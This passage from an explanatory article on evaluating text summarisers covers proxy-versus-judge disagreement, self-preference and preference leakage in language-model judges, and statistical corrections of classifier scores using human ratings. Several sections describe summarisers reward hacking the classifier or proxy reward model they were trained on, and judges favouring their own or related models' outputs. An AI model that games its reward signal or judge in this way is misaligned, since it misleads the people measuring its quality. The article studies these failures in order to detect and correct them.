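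Liu and colleagues describe the hinge-loss results as reward hacking. The gold model was a different and more accurate network, but its scores agreed with the proxy's and gave no sign of a problem. The judge came from the same family as the gold model but still disagreed with it, which suggests that the shared labels mattered more here than the type of network. However, no people rated the hinge-loss summaries, so the judge may have been wrong.

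The proxy and the judge also gave opposite results when Liu and colleagues applied the method to CNN/Daily Mail articles using only preferences about Reddit posts. The summaries from rejection sampling beat the human-written references 69% of the time according to the proxy, but only 40% of the time according to the judge.

On the same news articles, DPO scored 61% with the proxy and 37% with the judge. Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar test, with GPT-4 as the judge, on their own DPO summariser, which had also learned from Reddit preferences. Its summaries won 36% of comparisons with the references. The closeness of 36% and 37% may be a coincidence, since the summarisers were different, but it makes the proxy's 61% harder to believe.

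### How the prompt changed GPT-4's verdict

A language model can judge summaries without any training on people's choices, but which summary it prefers depends on how the prompt is worded. Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-4. The simple one asked which of two summaries better covered the most important points of a post. The concise one also told GPT-4 to look for a summary without unimportant details, because it had tended to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

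The table gives the share of comparisons that each of three sets of summaries won against the best summaries from PPO. One set came from DPO, one from the starting model, and one from PPO at a high sampling temperature.

| Evaluator | DPO | Starting model | PPO, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

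DPO loses to PPO with the simple prompt but beats it with the concise prompt, even though the summaries are the same. Human judgements favour DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it generally came closer to the human win rates. This was a sensible choice, but it means the same human judgements can't also serve as an independent test of how well the chosen prompt works.

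The human judges were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background. They gave 272 judgements on about 150 pairs for the comparison of DPO and PPO. The standard error of the 58% is therefore between 3 and 4 points, so DPO's advantage over PPO is likely but not certain.

GPT-4 also gave PPO's best summaries more wins than people did in all three comparisons, even with the concise prompt. The difference is largest for the starting model, which won 43% of the time when people judged and 32% when GPT-4 did. People and GPT-4 ranked the three sets in the same order, but someone who relied on GPT-4 would overestimate how much PPO improved the starting model.

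Rafailov and colleagues also measured how often judges agreed on individual pairs of summaries. In comparisons of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a person 70% of the time when given the simple prompt and 67% when given the concise one. Two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human judges.

This support is weaker than it may seem, because when two people agree only 65% of the time, a perfect judge should agree with each of them about 77% of the time, by the formula given earlier. The simple prompt also agreed with people more often on individual pairs, but its win rate put the wrong method ahead. A judge's errors don't affect the average if they cancel out, but the simple prompt's errors favoured PPO more often than DPO.

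GPT-4 could also miss an obvious error. In a separate test on chat, a user asked for 7 plus 2. GPT-4 chose the dataset's answer, "11", over a rambling one that correctly gave 9, and called the wrong answer accurate.

### Judges that prefer their own text

Large language models now often judge text written by other models, and sometimes their own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own output over other models'. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it alongside the effects of the texts' order, length and sentiment. An effect of sentiment would be a particular problem for summaries of complaints, because a judge that scores cheerful text higher would make the same mistake as the sentiment classifier in the headphone example.

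Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's text may really be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) makes this objection to tests that only count how often a judge picks its own text. One solution is to compare the judge's rating of its own text with other judges' ratings of it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models each answer medical questions and rank all eight answers. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer that the others placed fifth would typically be between third and fourth in the ranking by the model that wrote it. Even models whose answers were among the weakest did this, so real superiority can't explain the result.

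Other studies found larger differences between judges. On a set of difficult chat questions, *UDA* (2025) measured how judges rated their own answers relative to how other judges rated the same answers. The bias ranged from −38%, where a model underrated its own work, to +90%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

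In *Play Favorites*, the judges' bias towards their own text was small in absolute terms, but so were the differences between the models being judged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 points apart, roughly the size of the bias, so the bias could decide which of them ranked first.

Self-preference may also depend on how subjective the task is. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when models judged answers to questions about a passage, where the answer is a short excerpt from it. Checking such an answer is easier than deciding which of two summaries is better. For the same reason, asking "Does the article support this statement?" may lead to less self-preference than asking "Which summary do you prefer?", although none of these studies tested that directly.

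A judge can favour a summariser even when the judge did not write the summaries. In *Play Favorites*, GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further evidence that judges favour models from their own family after adjusting for quality, and evidence that they favour models that behave like them, regardless of family.

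Training can create that similarity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) mentions self-recognition and *preference leakage* as possible causes of self-preference. In preference leakage, a judge favours a model trained on data that the judge or a related model produced. For example, a summariser trained on GPT-4's preferences might win a later comparison judged by GPT-4 partly because it has learned to produce the kind of summary GPT-4 prefers. A new version of the same judge might not be independent enough to reveal this. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the risk in their rubric experiment by checking the results with models from three different developers.

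*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies a simpler precaution to summaries. Five language models summarised documents from five datasets, then judged one another's summaries along with human-written ones. The study excluded each model's judgement of its own summaries and averaged the other four models' judgements. This removes self-preference, but not any general preference for machine-written text that the five models share.

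All the judges still scored the human-written summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, in line with the study's human evaluation. A shared preference for machine-written text can't explain this result, because it would have favoured the machine-written summaries.

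## Estimating quality from classifier scores and a sample of human ratings

A second evaluator can reveal that a summariser has exploited the classifier used to train it, but the second evaluator's score also comes from a model. To measure how far a classifier's scores are from human ratings, researchers need people to rate some of the same summaries. A random sample is enough to estimate the classifier's average error and correct its score for the whole collection.

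In an invented case, a summariser has written 10,000 summaries and an entailment classifier passes 90% of them. People check a random 200 against their sources, with these results:

| | People pass | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes | 58% | 33% | 91% |
| Classifier rejects | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The researcher wants to know what share of the 10,000 summaries human raters would pass. The estimate from the 200 ratings alone is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The classifier's 90% has a standard error of only 0.3 points, but it measures the share the classifier passes rather than the share human raters would pass.

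### Subtracting the average error

In the sample, the classifier passes 31 points more than people do. Subtracting 31 from the 90% for the whole collection gives 59%. As a formula, with c and h equal to 1 when the classifier and the human rater pass a summary and 0 when they reject it,

estimate = p − (1/n) Σⱼ (cⱼ − hⱼ),

where p is the classifier's pass rate on the whole collection and n is the number of rated summaries.

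*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method that also covers quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid regardless of the classifier's accuracy, though a more accurate classifier makes them narrower.

A valid interval can still be wide. Here the classifier and the raters disagree on 35% of the sample, so the differences c − h have variance 0.35 − 0.31² = 0.254. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.254/200 + 0.09/10,000), or 3.6 points, slightly larger than the 3.5 points from the human ratings alone. The formula gives the classifier full weight, even though its verdicts on individual summaries correlate only weakly with people's.

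### Giving the classifier less weight

The method of *control variates* starts from the human ratings and uses the classifier only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = h̄ + λ(p − c̄),

where h̄ and c̄ are the sample pass rates of people and the classifier. The classifier passes 91% of the sample but 90% of the collection, so the sample probably contains slightly too many good summaries, and the human pass rate of 60% is probably slightly too high. The weight λ determines how much to lower it. With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the classifier, and with λ = 1 it is the 59% from before.

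The best weight is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the classifier's:

λ = (0.58 − 0.91 × 0.60)/(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.034/0.082 ≈ 0.42.

This gives an estimate of 59.6% with a standard error of 3.4 points.

Pass-or-fail verdicts allow a more intuitive calculation of the same number. People passed 64% of the sampled summaries that the classifier passed (58/91) and 22% of those it rejected (2/9). The classifier passed 90% of the whole collection and rejected 10%, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 58/91 + 0.1 × 2/9, which is again about 59.6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight λ is the difference between the two human pass rates.

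Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used control variates to evaluate summaries in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). They proved that no other unbiased estimate from the same metric and ratings has a lower worst-case variance. *PPI++* (2023) adds a similar weight to prediction-powered inference, and the two methods use the same formula for a simple average.

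How much the classifier helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its outputs and the human ratings. The best weighting multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². Here ρ is 0.034/√(0.082 × 0.24), or about 0.24, and ρ² is about 0.06. The classifier therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 6%, so 188 ratings with it are as informative as 200 without it. Halving the number of ratings would require a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

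A classifier that passes nearly everything can't reach that correlation. This one passed 91% of summaries while people passed 60%, so even if it had passed every summary that people passed, the correlation could be at most 0.39 and the saving at most 15%. The classifier's probabilities may correlate better with human ratings than its pass-or-fail labels do, because they distinguish clear passes from narrow ones.

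The saving also requires many more classifier scores than human ratings. If the classifier scored only the 200 rated summaries, p would equal c̄ and the adjustment would be zero.

### How many labels this saves in practice

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on four summarisers of CNN/Daily Mail articles and on question-answering systems. With standard metrics such as ROUGE and a measure of sentence similarity, it reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

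Disagreement between raters is part of the reason. If γ is the variance due to raters divided by the variance in quality between summaries, the number of ratings falls by a factor of

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ).

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average of many people's ratings, not with one person's. For overall summary quality, Chaganty and colleagues measured a γ of 1.00. A metric with ρ = 0.5 would then reduce the ratings needed by a factor of 2/1.75, or 12.5%. If raters were perfectly consistent, the same metric would reduce them by 25%. With γ = 1, even a perfect metric could only halve the number of ratings.

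Having workers correct each summary and measuring how much they changed reduced γ to 0.36. But the corrections cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings. By the variance formula, corrections need about two-thirds as many summaries for the same precision relative to the spread in quality, so the total cost would still be about 80% higher. Corrections also measure a different kind of quality, since a summary that needs few edits is not necessarily one that readers rate highly.

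Language-model judges have done somewhat better. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used control variates to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. Existing judges and reward models reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2%. A judge trained further on people's ratings of other chatbots reduced it by up to 24.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50 with the human labels.

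Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as labels. They repeated each test with 1,000 such samples. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. The intervals from the weighted correction contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide.

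However, each correction used only about 41 to 49 human votes. A rough calculation from those votes alone gives 90% intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. The human labels were valuable for revealing the judges' bias, but they did not make the judges' scores useful.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using with this kind of correction if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The classifier in the invented case has a ρ² of 0.06, well below the 0.2 threshold.

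### Correcting for known error rates

An older method comes from medicine, where some healthy people test positive on a screening test and some sick people test negative. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, warn that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and give a correction.

For summaries, the test's *sensitivity* is the share of good summaries that the classifier passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad ones that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good summaries, the classifier's pass rate is

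p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented case, sensitivity is 58/60, or 0.967, and specificity is 7/40, or 0.175. The estimate is 0.075/0.142, or 53%. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives it a standard error of about 16 percentage points, more than four times that of the human ratings alone.

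The estimate is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is small. Dividing by 0.142 turns a one-point change in the classifier's pass rate into a change of about 7 points in the estimate. If the classifier had rejected 16 of the 80 bad summaries in the sample instead of 14, the estimate would have been 60% instead of 53%. If a classifier passes good and bad summaries equally often, the denominator is zero and the pass rate contains no information about quality.

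Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction has higher variance than subtracting the average error, unless the classifier is perfect. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the correction's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100.

Lee and colleagues still recommend Rogan and Gladen's formula for language-model judges, because error rates may stay the same when the share of good outputs changes. The average error changes with that share. With the error rates above, the classifier overstates quality by 31 points when 60% of summaries are good, but by only about 5 points when 90% are. Subtracting 31 points from the score of a much better collection would therefore give an estimate that is far too low. The formula would be right on average for both collections, as long as sensitivity and specificity were the same.

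Lee and colleagues compared their correction with estimating quality directly from the same number of human labels. When sensitivity equals specificity and half the outputs are good, the correction has lower variance only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena had error rates low enough for the correction to have lower variance, although GPT-4.1-mini's were low enough on another chatbot benchmark.

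Some newer methods model the error rates in more detail. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes them in a maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them vary by type of output.

### Correcting a jury's verdicts on framing

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) estimates how often summaries are *framed*, meaning that emphasis, omission or evaluative wording steers readers towards one interpretation of the news. Three language models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled 15,499 XSum summaries from 27 summarisers by majority vote. Pastorino and Moosavi used human labels to correct these automatic ones.

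An expert in framing analysis then labelled a random sample of 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The experts labelled as framed 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had labelled as framed, and 16.3% of those it had labelled as not framed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.616.

Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each summary that the jury called framed as 0.778 and every other summary as 0.163. A summariser's corrected rate is

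0.163 + 0.615 × (the jury's rate).

The correction changes a jury rate of 20% to about 29%, and one of 80% to about 66%. It narrows the differences between summarisers but can't change their order, since a higher jury rate always gives a higher corrected rate. This formula therefore can't produce the small changes of rank that the paper mentions among the middle systems.

The method is the same as counting passed summaries as 0.64 and rejected ones as 0.22 in the invented case. It works for the whole collection from which the experts' sample came. Applying the same two weights to each summariser separately is riskier, because the weights depend on how common framing is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the relevant formula. The share of positive verdicts that are correct is

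sensitivity × θ / [sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)].

Suppose the jury called half of the 320 summaries framed, which fits the reported kappa. Its sensitivity would then be 0.83 and its specificity 0.79. If those rates were the same for every summariser, the correction would work as follows:

| True framing rate | Jury's rate | Share of "framed" verdicts that are correct | Corrected rate |
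|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| 47% | 50% | 78% | 47% |
| 90% | 77% | 97% | 63% |

The corrected rate is right only for a summariser whose framing rate matches that of the experts' sample. For the summariser that seldom frames, the jury's uncorrected 27% was closer to the truth than the corrected 33%. A true gap of 80 points between the extreme systems shrinks to 30.

The sample contains only about 12 summaries per summariser, too few to estimate separate weights. It also contains none of the human-written references that the paper uses as its baseline. Pastorino and Moosavi conclude that several large language models frame more often than people do, but this depends on the jury treating human and machine summaries alike.

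### When the correction fails

Rogan and Gladen's formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity differ between systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model judge two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points lower after a correction that used the same error rates for both models.

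The correction made the error worse because it used the same error rates for both estimates. Subtracting one estimate from the other then leaves the raw gap divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which can enlarge the gap but can't reverse its sign. The divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, which turned a raw gap of −12.7 into −33. For Gemma's answers it was only 0.09, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

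With separate labels for each model, the weighted correction gave Gemma a lead of 14.9 points. The direction was correct, but the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still did not contain the true value. Fiedler advises researchers to weaken their claims when a judge is this poor, rather than look for the estimator with the most favourable result.

Comparing systems by raw scores can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

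Further training can also make old labels misleading. Suppose the summariser in the invented case trains on the classifier's score until the classifier passes 97% of its summaries, up from 90%, while people would still pass 60%. Subtracting the old error of 31 points gives 66%, and the weighted estimate rises to 62%. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 102%, which is impossible and therefore a sign that something is wrong. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier probably accepted a larger share of the faulty summaries after the summariser was trained on its scores, so error rates measured beforehand would not have applied.

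Statistical correction cannot remove an error that the raters share with the classifier. If both rate fluent summaries highly despite invented job titles, or favour copying, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did, those summaries will still raise the corrected score.

### Reporting a classifier score

A researcher who has to report a classifier score can use this procedure:

1. *Define the target.* Write down the question that people will answer about each summary, and say which summariser and documents the result is meant to describe.
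2. *Finish training first.* Choose the final version of the summariser and fix the classifier's pass threshold before collecting the ratings. Anyone who uses the ratings to choose between versions needs a new sample for the final estimate.
3. *Draw a random sample.* Don't select summaries because the classifier passed them or seemed unsure. About 200 ratings give a 95% interval of roughly ±7 points when the pass rate is near 60%, and ±5 points takes about 370. Arawjo's software refuses to report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but an interval from 15 would be very wide.
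4. *Have people check the source.* Hide the classifier's verdicts from them, and have two people rate some of the same summaries to measure disagreement. In Chaganty and colleagues' question-answering study, making raters highlight the text that supported their decision improved the ratings at no extra cost.
5. *Publish the comparison.* Report how often both pass a summary, how often only one does, and how often neither does. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and the correlation from these four numbers.
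6. *Choose the estimate by its precision.* Report the human pass rate with its interval. Add the weighted estimate if the classifier is informative enough to narrow it.
7. *Label each system separately.* To compare summarisers, collect ratings for each one, preferably on the same documents, and report an interval for the difference.
8. *Disclose how the classifier was involved.* Say whether it supplied the training reward, selected the training data or chose the final version.

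If the classifier in the invented case also supplied the reward, the report could read: "Human raters passed 60% of a random sample of 200 summaries (95% interval 53% to 67%). The classifier used in training passed 90% of all 10,000 summaries. In the sample, it passed 66 of the 80 summaries that the raters rejected."
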